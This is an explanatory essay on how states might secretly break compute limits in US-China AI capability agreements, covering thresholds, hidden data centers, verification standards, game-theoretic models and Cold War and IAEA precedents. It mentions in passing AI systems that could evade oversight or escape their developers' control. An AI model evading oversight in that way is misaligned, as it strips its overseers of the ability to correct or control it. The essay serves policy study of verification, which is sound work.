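# Fear of undetected cheating as an obstacle to AI capability agreements

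## What would an AI capability agreement limit, and what counts as cheating?

An AI capability agreement is an agreement between states to limit how capable AI systems may become. So far such agreements have only been proposed, mostly by researchers and campaigners who fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. The United States and China would be the most important parties, since most frontier AI development (work on the most capable current systems) happens there. Both might be safer if both held back. But a government that stops its own companies needs some assurance that its rival has stopped too, and is not training a stronger system in secret. How serious that worry is depends first on what the parties would promise and how one of them could break the promise.

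### Training runs, chips and data centers

Almost all important AI systems today are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. To produce the weights, developers choose a numerical score for how well the network does some task, and a computer then adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the score (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). This process is called training, and a single instance of it is a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants a halt to superintelligence. The treaty defines training broadly, to include both pre-training, in which a network first picks up general patterns from very large datasets, and post-training, the later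 rounds that modify an existing model. Using a finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference and does not change the weights.

All of this takes a huge amount of arithmetic. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, usually written as a power of ten. 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much. Compute is the processing power that supplies these operations. It comes from AI chips, which are designed to do the arithmetic of neural networks in bulk. The common yardstick is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Any hardware of equal performance counts as one H100-equivalent. Developers install thousands of such chips in data centers, which are buildings with the electricity, cooling and networking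 to run them together.

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods. A treaty therefore cannot ban the hardware without also ending the ordinary use of AI, and an inspector cannot tell what the chips in a building are being used for just by counting them.

### Why the proposals limit compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability itself, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. In a post on the reasoning behind the draft's thresholds, MIRI adds that once tests reveal a dangerous ability, the dangerous model already exists, and it may be too late to contain it. An agreement would then have to police the running of that model as well as the training of new ones. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute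 Governance*, reject capability tests as the main trigger for a halt because they miss failures that nobody has foreseen. A compute limit avoids these difficulties, since engineers can estimate the FLOP of a planned run before it starts. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous a model is can also still agree on a number.

The compute threshold is a rough proxy for danger, and it becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about threefold each year, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster. Even at the slower rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years after signing would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at signing. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel regularly lower the threshold, guided by capability tests.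 Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research into new algorithms. Without some such measure, a cheater would need less hardware each year to gain the same prohibited advantage.

### Four thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors an activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four give figures.

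The strictest proposal, a draft by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to stop people from greatly improving powerful models whose weights are already public. Any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At the permissive end, Aguirre's proposal and a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. Both also cap computing speed, which limits how fast an AI system can operate once it exists. In the worked example in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, the US government first asks companies to stop any run above the limit, and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not follow.

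| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
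| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for a halt above some threshold, but they mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, list it as a ban. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit of 10^27 would allow runs fifty times larger. The limit of 10^24 would rule out even a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by MIRI's figures. It is also well below the thresholds in existing law. A commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and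 that a Californian law, SB 53, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26.

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. It concludes that the limit should lie below today's frontier, though its team admits that even 10^24 is a gamble.

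### How long a forbidden run would take

The length of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the combined speed of its chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose a developer gets 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A cluster of 10,000 H100s then performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. It reaches 10^24 FLOP in about three days, 10^25 in 29 days, and 10^27 in about eight years.

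The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, supplies only 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second and would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% use and a less precise number format in which the chips run faster. Either way, the cluster is too slow to be very useful for cheating. A state could try to link sixty such clusters, which together would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month, but the draft counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, wherever they are.

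A lower limit on training compute gives more protection against dangerous AI, but it is also much easier to break in secret because a cheater needs fewer chips. To finish a banned training run within a month, a state needs roughly 1,000 H100s if the ban starts at 10^24 FLOP and nearly a million if it starts at 10^27. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of ten megawatts for 10,000 chips, the first group would draw about one megawatt and the second about a thousand. MIRI concedes that higher thresholds would be easier to monitor and says it gave this consideration little weight. A government that worries mainly about its rival might well give it more.

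### Three ways to cheat

A covert project is AI development that breaches an agreement and that a state hides from the other parties. Koopmanschap and Barten divide preventing such projects into three problems, each corresponding to a different way of cheating.

The most direct way to cheat is to do forbidden work inside a declared data center. The operator might claim that chips are answering users' questions when they are training a model, or split one large training run into many small ones that each stay under the limit. Because the other parties know where these chips are, their inspectors can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. Where doubt remains, Scher and colleagues would have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to work, since in the worst case someone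 can cut the power to the whole site.

A state can also divert new chips on their way from the factory to a monitored site, but the concentrated supply chain makes this harder. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. With so few companies to watch, monitors could follow each chip from fabrication through packaging to installation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible at present.

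The remaining way to cheat is to hold back some of the chips a state owned when the agreement began and run them in an undeclared building. Diverted chips would end up in such buildings too. Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to find and register every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, but a government could leave chips off the register without the register showing the omission. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first for hidden facilities as thresholds fall, because small facilities look much like ordinary commercial buildings.

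*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs as separate violations, so a hidden facility can be a breach before it has trained anything. This is useful because the other side can object during construction, when a forbidden run may still be months away. But it also means that some breaches matter very little. A university that failed to register 20 H100s would violate the draft by Scher and colleagues, yet it would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP with them. Governments fear a significant violation, one large enough to change the balance of power or the risk to others.

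### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Detecting and responding to a breach involves monitoring, verification and enforcement, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing. States can do some of this without permission, using their own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which arms controllers call national technical means. The rest depends on cooperative access, such as inspections, records or devices that the monitored state has agreed to allow. Verification means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether a party is complying. Enforcement means making a party comply or penalizing it for failing to.

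Suppose a meter shows a steady ten-megawatt load at a site registered for inference. Reading the meter is monitoring. Deciding that the load comes from a forbidden training run, and not from a busy month of customer requests, is verification, and if the analysts are wrong, they have raised a false alarm. Cutting the power or imposing sanctions is enforcement. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the process to taxation, where an employer withholds tax in advance, an auditor later checks the accounts, and the authorities collect whatever is still owed. Enforcement can also come before verification, as withholding does. For example, a chip that shuts itself down at a set number of FLOP enforces the limit with no auditor present.

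Wasil and colleagues ask that verification be reliable and early, meaning that it is very likely to detect a violation and does so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, while others still have time to respond. The arithmetic above suggests that this is a demanding standard. A state with 10,000 H100s in a hidden building would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, and after a year it could have put more than a hundred times the permitted compute into a single model.

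The rival that kept its word has meanwhile closed its own largest projects. Its satellite images and inspections show nothing unusual, but they would show the same if the other side were honest, so it has no reason to restart. Its position worsens as it keeps complying, and it may learn the truth only when the other state uses the new system. In an open race, a government at least has some idea of how it compares with its rivals. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this suspicion alone could undermine the whole agreement, even if neither side is cheating.

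## Why can fear of cheating block a deal that both sides would prefer?

Once the United States and China have agreed on a compute limit, each must decide whether to keep to it. If both comply, the outcome is mutual restraint, and if neither does, it is mutual racing. Either country could also secretly train past the limit while the other complies. We assume that both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, since otherwise they would have no reason to negotiate, and that each regards complying while its rival cheats as the worst outcome. The stability of the deal then depends on how each government ranks cheating while its rival complies.

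### Two games with the same worst outcome

A government in a prisoner's dilemma would most like to cheat while its rival complies. Cheating is its best choice whatever its rival does, so reassurance about the rival does not change its decision. A government in an assurance game, which some authors call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, would most like both sides to comply. It complies if it is sure its rival will, and cheats only to avoid falling behind.

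| Outcome for a government | Rank in a prisoner's dilemma | Rank in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats, the rival complies | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It complies, the rival cheats | 4 | 4 |

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to relations between states. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, and they would all rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter therefore stays only if he expects the rest to stay, so the hunt can fail even though they all prefer stag. A hunter may worry that another has misunderstood the plan, lacks self-control, or distrusts somebody else in the group. Voicing this worry makes things worse, because it gives the others more reason to expect him to leave.

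A government cannot bind its successors, so a rival that is content today may not stay content. Many of the steps that make one state safer also make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Under a compute limit, a government might hide a reserve of chips only so that it could catch up if its rival cheated. A rival that discovered the reserve could not tell it from preparation for a secret training run.

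Officials may also fail to consider the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never considered the case in which neither did. Britain would be much worse off if Russia built alone, so the author favored building.

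Writers on AI disagree about which game the two governments are playing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes a prisoner's dilemma between two countries considering a pause in frontier development. In the worked example, one-sided cheating scores 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5, mutual racing 1.0 and one-sided compliance 0.6. Cheating raises the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 20%, but the cheater wins all the strategic control it would otherwise share. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue instead that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. They give mutual restraint 10 points, one-sided cheating 2, mutual racing 1 and one-sided compliance 0. Cheating scores so low because even the winner would risk a war, loss of control over its own system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

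These numbers are illustrative, and which ones apply depends on how dangerous a government believes its own secret system would be. An agreement has to make cheating unattractive in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in an assurance game each side only needs to be confident that the other is complying, though even that can be hard to achieve.

### When does signing pay?

A government deciding whether to sign may not know how its rival ranks the outcomes, but it can still estimate the chance, q, that the rival will cheat. Let d be the chance that monitors detect the cheating in time to respond, G the government's gain from mutual restraint, and L its loss from undetected cheating. Mutual racing counts as zero because that is what the government gets if it refuses to sign.

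With probability 1 − q the rival complies, and the government gains G. With probability q the rival cheats. Monitors then catch the breach in time with probability d, and both sides go back to racing, which scores zero. With probability 1 − d they miss it, and the government loses L. Signing therefore pays when

(1 − q)G > q(1 − d)L

or, after rearranging, when

d > 1 − (1 − q)G / (qL).

Suppose the loss from undetected cheating is ten times the gain from mutual restraint (L = 10G). A government that sees a 50% chance that its rival will cheat (q = 0.5) needs a detection probability (d) above 0.9. If it sees a 10% chance, it needs a detection probability above only 0.1. If it is certain that the rival will cheat, no detection probability below 1 is enough, because the best possible outcome is a return to the race. The table gives the value that d must exceed for other combinations.

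| Chance that the rival cheats (q) | L = G | L = 10G | L = 100G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none needed | none needed | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | none needed | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Fear of cheating can block a deal even when neither side plans to cheat. Suppose two governments are in an assurance game, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will cheat. Each also believes that its loss from undetected cheating (L) would be ten times its gain from mutual restraint (G), and monitors would catch 80% of violations in time. By signing, each expects to gain 0.5G from the chance that the other complies and to lose 0.5 × 0.2 × 10G, or G, from the chance that the other cheats undetected. The expected loss is larger, so both refuse to sign, although both would have complied.

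The values of q and L are beliefs, and two governments can form different beliefs about the same rival. Jervis gives the example of Britain and France between the world wars. France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and in the first years after 1918 it was also willing to sacrifice more for its security. In the terms used here, France had a higher q and a higher L, so it would have demanded much better detection than Britain before signing the same treaty.

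Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still allow cooperation. With racing rescored as zero, the points they assign make G equal to 9 and L equal to 1. Signing is then the better choice, even with no monitoring, unless the chance of cheating is above 90%. But this result depends heavily on their view that a race is almost as bad as defeat. If L were ten times G, a government with no monitoring would refuse to sign if it thought the chance of cheating was above about 9%. An official who thinks the race is dangerous but winnable will have a ratio of L to G closer to the second case.

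The condition's biggest simplification is treating q and d as independent, although a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of cheating equals the chance of escaping detection, so q = 1 − d. With L = 10G, signing is then worthwhile once d passes about 0.73. If q were instead fixed at 0.5, d would have to pass 0.9. How strongly detection deters cheating depends on the cheater's own calculation. The rival's fears also affect q, because a rival in an assurance game cheats when it expects to be cheated. A government that builds up its defenses against cheating may therefore make its rival more likely to cheat.

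The condition also leaves out time. Gan notes that chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a secret program that starts later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In the calibrated example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years in. The chance of timely detection would therefore fall even if the inspectors were as good as before. The condition also ignores the cost of inspections and false alarms, which could end a deal that both sides were honoring. Finally, it assigns a detected breach a value of zero, which assumes that a government that had paused could resume the race from where it would otherwise have been.

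### Could a secret lead be decisive?

Jervis thinks that, of the four payoffs, the loss from being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait for clear evidence and respond. In Jervis's view, conditions for cooperation are best when a state would lose little if its rival cheated on an arms agreement (a low L) but would lose a lot in the long run if the agreement collapsed (a high G).

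Governments have argued about L before. Jervis recalls that opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough margin to tolerate a Soviet lead. Its advocates answered that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." Many people now make a similar claim about AI. An essay in Lawfare criticizes the race but still warns that whoever comes second could be annihilated in a war against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance.

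The argument for a very large L begins with AI doing AI research. If a better system speeds up work on its successor, a small lead can grow. In Gan's scenario, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They cover the first half of that distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three. A three-month lead would therefore matter much more at the end than at the beginning. These figures are assumptions, but they show why a government might find even a short period of undetected cheating intolerable.

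*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects claims that better AI could give a state a "decisive strategic advantage" over others. One is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. One suggested route is an industrial explosion in which robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance," a state could use cyberweapons or advanced drones to subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly," it would no longer have to fear those weapons, and its rivals would be at its mercy.

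Katzke and Futerman accept a decisive advantage for the sake of argument, but they say it would require military capability to advance extremely fast. If it improved gradually, other states could develop their own systems and keep rough parity. They add, citing work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, that a state need not be at the frontier to remain competitive. The new system would also have to deprive nuclear powers of a credible threat to retaliate, because the leading state might not be willing to risk losing even one large city.

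Katzke and Futerman also think that rivals would see a gradual lead coming and could sabotage it or attack before it became decisive. This is less reassuring if the leader's project is covert, since rivals may not know about the lead. Slow diffusion and nuclear deterrence would still protect them.

Even a successful breach may not win the race. In Gan's calibration, a follower that secretly advances from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader after a year. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and loses this source once it is ahead. The follower's lead therefore hurts the leader only if it is useful in itself, for instance to coerce the leader during the pause. This result does not apply to a breach by the leader, which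 never depended on the follower's ideas. China might therefore have more to fear from American cheating than the United States has from Chinese cheating, at least while American developers are ahead.

How much a government would lose also depends on what the winner does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to signal that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate another state's sovereignty. A credible signal would lower L even if detection did not improve. But the promise is about how a future government would behave when nobody could resist it, and it is hard to see what could make that promise fully credible.

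The existing arguments do not justify any particular value of L. A government that expects a strategic monopoly might put L at 100G. If it thought the other side was as likely to cheat as not, it would demand a detection probability above 0.99. With the same estimate of cheating, a government that expects slow diffusion and a working nuclear deterrent might put L near G and need hardly any detection. The two governments could therefore agree on how well satellites and inspectors would detect cheating and still disagree about whether to sign.

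### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

Better information seems the obvious way to reduce fear of cheating, and Jervis recommends inspection when each side is ready to cooperate if the other does. Two formal models of technology races complicate this advice. Neither model includes an agreement, so both describe the race that follows if governments refuse to sign or a deal collapses.

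In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and something in between if another team succeeds. This intermediate payoff falls as the enmity between teams rises, and at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They find the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

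For two teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the model gives no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skimping on safety brings a large advantage. More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do.

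Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They study two states facing the same choice between safety and speed, and add a measure of "decisiveness," which is how reliably a small lead in performance produces victory. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, with high enmity, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.5, half of what it could gain by abandoning safety entirely, wins about 95% of the time. In less decisive races, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, and public knowledge reduces risk.

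Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 more than a thousand. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close competitor, and it pushed the United States to speed up a satellite program it had neglected. These cases fit the theory, but the paper has only four selected examples, including South Africa's nuclear program and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which are too few to test it.

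Judging by the models, checking that a rival is below the compute limit in an AI agreement differs from learning how good its researchers are. If a deal broke down after both governments had discovered that they were almost level, they might race more recklessly than if they hadn't known. This doesn't prove that verification does harm, because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, once agreements are possible, information also lets each state make its own behavior depend on what the other does. In the models, belief in a decisive lead has two opposing effects on the decision to sign. It raises L, but it also raises G by making an open race more dangerous.

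### Would governments that fear AI still cheat?

A common reply to the fear of cheating is that a government frightened enough to sign an agreement would be too frightened to build the forbidden system in secret. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, observes that neither Washington nor Beijing benefits from losing control of systems that can evade oversight or speed up the development of their own successors. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a formal version of the argument, in which Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modeled the choice between safe development and racing as a prisoner's dilemma. They found that once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, the game changes and mutual restraint becomes stable.

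The reply applies to the most reckless kind of cheating. A government that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone has little reason to build one in a hidden data center. But an agreement would presumably set its limit some way below the level at which the parties expect disaster. A party that cheats by going slightly over the limit may see little added danger, and it shares that danger with the whole world while keeping the military and economic advantage for itself. Parties that are more afraid of AI may agree on a lower limit and then face the same temptation to exceed it.

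A government can also fear its rival more than it fears the technology. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it counts the result as equally bad whether China loses control or wins a decisive advantage. A government that cares only about its own survival will choose the 10% risk.

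Tan argues that in a race already under way, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to the choice between waiting and deploying. Ruin would fall on both sides whichever of them caused it, so it appears in the payoffs from both waiting and deploying and cancels out. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival will press ahead anyway. The risk no longer cancels completely if a second racer adds to the danger, as in Gan's example, where the chance of catastrophe is 20% with one country racing and 40% with two. Tan's conclusion is compatible with that of Abraham and colleagues, who consider governments that have not yet decided whether to race. In the notation used above, Tan starts with q close to 1, where a promise of restraint is worth little however frightening AI may be.

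Fear of AI can even weaken an agreement, because the side that discovers cheating has to be willing to respond. Gan tests a case in which an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a full pause carries about 2%. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond to a breach isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Until then, a government that was less afraid of AI than its partner could cheat openly and expect no response.

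## How sure of catching a cheat must a state be?

A government that is ready to respond to cheating must first detect it. Under the condition for signing above, a government that fears a decisive loss may need a detection probability of 99% or more. Negotiators of the Cold War nuclear treaties were less exacting and did not require certainty. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that verification experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an unattainable capability. These experts asked whether verification was adequate and graded their confidence from high to very low.

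### Adequate verification

During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT II, a treaty to cap their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Each side would check the other's compliance by national technical means, mainly satellites. In February 1978 Paul Warnke, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the US Senate in a report that the expected treaty was "adequately verifiable." His agency accepted that the Soviets might get away with some cheating, but argued that American weapons programs would keep it from altering the strategic balance. The agency said that any cheating large enough to alter the balance "would be discovered in time to make an appropriate response."

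Whether verification is adequate in this sense depends on how large a breach must be before it matters, how soon monitors notice it, and what the other side can then do about it. Strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. The United States could tolerate some uncertainty about Soviet missiles because it had the forces, industry and research programs to respond to a surprise. The agency would accept that uncertainty only as long as the treaty did not unduly restrict these programs.

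Monitors also had plenty of time to detect cheating. President Carter (1979), in *Remarks at the Annual Convention of the American Newspaper Publishers Association*, pointed out that a nuclear submarine takes several years to build and that missile silos are large and quite visible. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University argued that a new weapon must go through development, testing, production and deployment, and that the United States had a reasonable chance of observing each stage. By their calculation, even if the Soviets had a 50% chance of hiding any one stage, their chance of hiding all four would be only 0.5^4, or about 6%. This assumes that hiding one stage does not make it easier to hide the next, but a state that had learned how to avoid the satellites would have a better chance of hiding later stages too.

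Warnke's agency observed that American analysts would describe a detection chance of slightly under 50% as "low confidence," but a Soviet official planning to cheat would probably see it as a high risk. The agency also compared the treaty with having no treaty, since American intelligence would have to watch Soviet missiles either way. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that an agreement with some unverifiable elements might still be better than none.

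Critics found this too forgiving. In *The Verification Issue*, the Heritage Foundation rejected the assumption that secret cheating would bring only insignificant advantages. It argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and its main example was the SS-25, a missile it said the Soviets had developed in breach of SALT II.

### Effective verification

President Reagan called for "effective" verification instead. His arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, explained the term in an address in December 1987, a week after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Nitze wanted to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way and, if it had, to "detect such violations in time to respond as necessary." The text of the address is in a declassified CIA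 file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

This is so close to Warnke's wording that it is hard to find a difference of principle. The practical difference was that the INF Treaty let American inspectors count Soviet missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor the plant that had assembled the SS-20, the missile that most worried NATO. Nitze still would not promise that the Soviets couldn't hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of such a guarantee, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory.

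Nitze answered that hidden missiles would be of little use because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to operate them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that he told senators a secret force large enough to matter would involve great cost and risk, and would become steadily less reliable.

Two later statements made the standard more demanding. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes Nitze's definition from the INF hearings, which also required the response to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation." In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that monitors should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations, even if the violations posed no immediate risk. Small breaches can still be informative. For example, two SS-12 missiles turned up at a base from which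 the Soviets should already have removed them. Hafemeister judges that none of the six INF violations in a 1993 report to Congress, including this one, was militarily significant, and attributes them mostly to sloppiness and disagreements about procedure.

### Seven inspections or three

Governments have also disagreed about how much checking would be enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States asked for seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. An inspection could reassure the government that sent the inspectors,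 but it also gave them a chance to spy.

Suppose that seismographs recorded 70 ambiguous events in the Soviet Union each year and that five of them were secret tests. Suppose that inspectors chose sites at random and recognized any test site they visited. Seven inspections would then have a 42% chance of catching at least one test, and three would have a 20% chance. Seismologists could improve these estimates, but they could not say whether a 42% chance was enough or whether the extra 22 percentage points were worth four more visits by foreign inspectors.

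The disagreement over four inspections was not the only cause of the failure, because the two governments also disputed other matters, including how inspectors would work and what the treaty would say. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Negotiators did not complete a full ban until 1996, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999.

### The numbers nuclear inspectors use

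The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from reactors and fuel plants to build them. It has gone further than the Cold War negotiators in putting numbers on its standards. Its 2001 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to convert each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, cautiously assuming that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested its methods. Its time limits for detecting a diversion roughly match these estimates.

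| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts | Time limit for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

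Even these goals do not guarantee a timely warning. A state that diverted plutonium metal could turn it into finished bomb parts within ten days, so inspectors who met their one-month goal could still be about three weeks too late to stop the state.

For inspections that count and measure material, the IAEA used two target detection probabilities, a high one of 90% and a low one of 20%. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with one kilogram of plutonium each, and a state secretly empties eight of them. Inspectors who open containers at random must open 25 to have a 90% chance of finding an empty one, but only three to have a 20% chance. The agency also usually limited the chance of a false alarm, in which its statistics show missing material when nobody has taken any, to 5% or less. Inspectors have to investigate every such alarm.

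The IAEA kept the same significant quantities and conversion times in the glossary's 2022 edition, but it now sets separate performance targets for each state. This change began in the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states already under inspection. A 90% chance of noticing an empty container does not help inspectors detect a secret plant they never visit.

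The same problem would arise with AI chips. Suppose a state registers 10,000 H100s and then secretly moves 1,000 of them to another building. If inspectors checked just 22 randomly chosen entries in the register, they would have a 90% chance of finding a missing chip, provided the state could not disguise the gaps. Checking the register would not reveal chips that the state had never registered.

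### How much hidden compute would be significant?

An AI capability agreement would need its own version of the significant quantity. Daley, who considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs, suggests that the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. The compute threshold is a poor guide to which breaches are significant. If both governments keep models they trained with 10^26 FLOP before signing, a secret run of 10^25 FLOP using the same algorithms would produce a worse model than the ones they already have. But a cheater could also spend those 10^25 FLOP on training its best existing model further, and that might be a serious breach.

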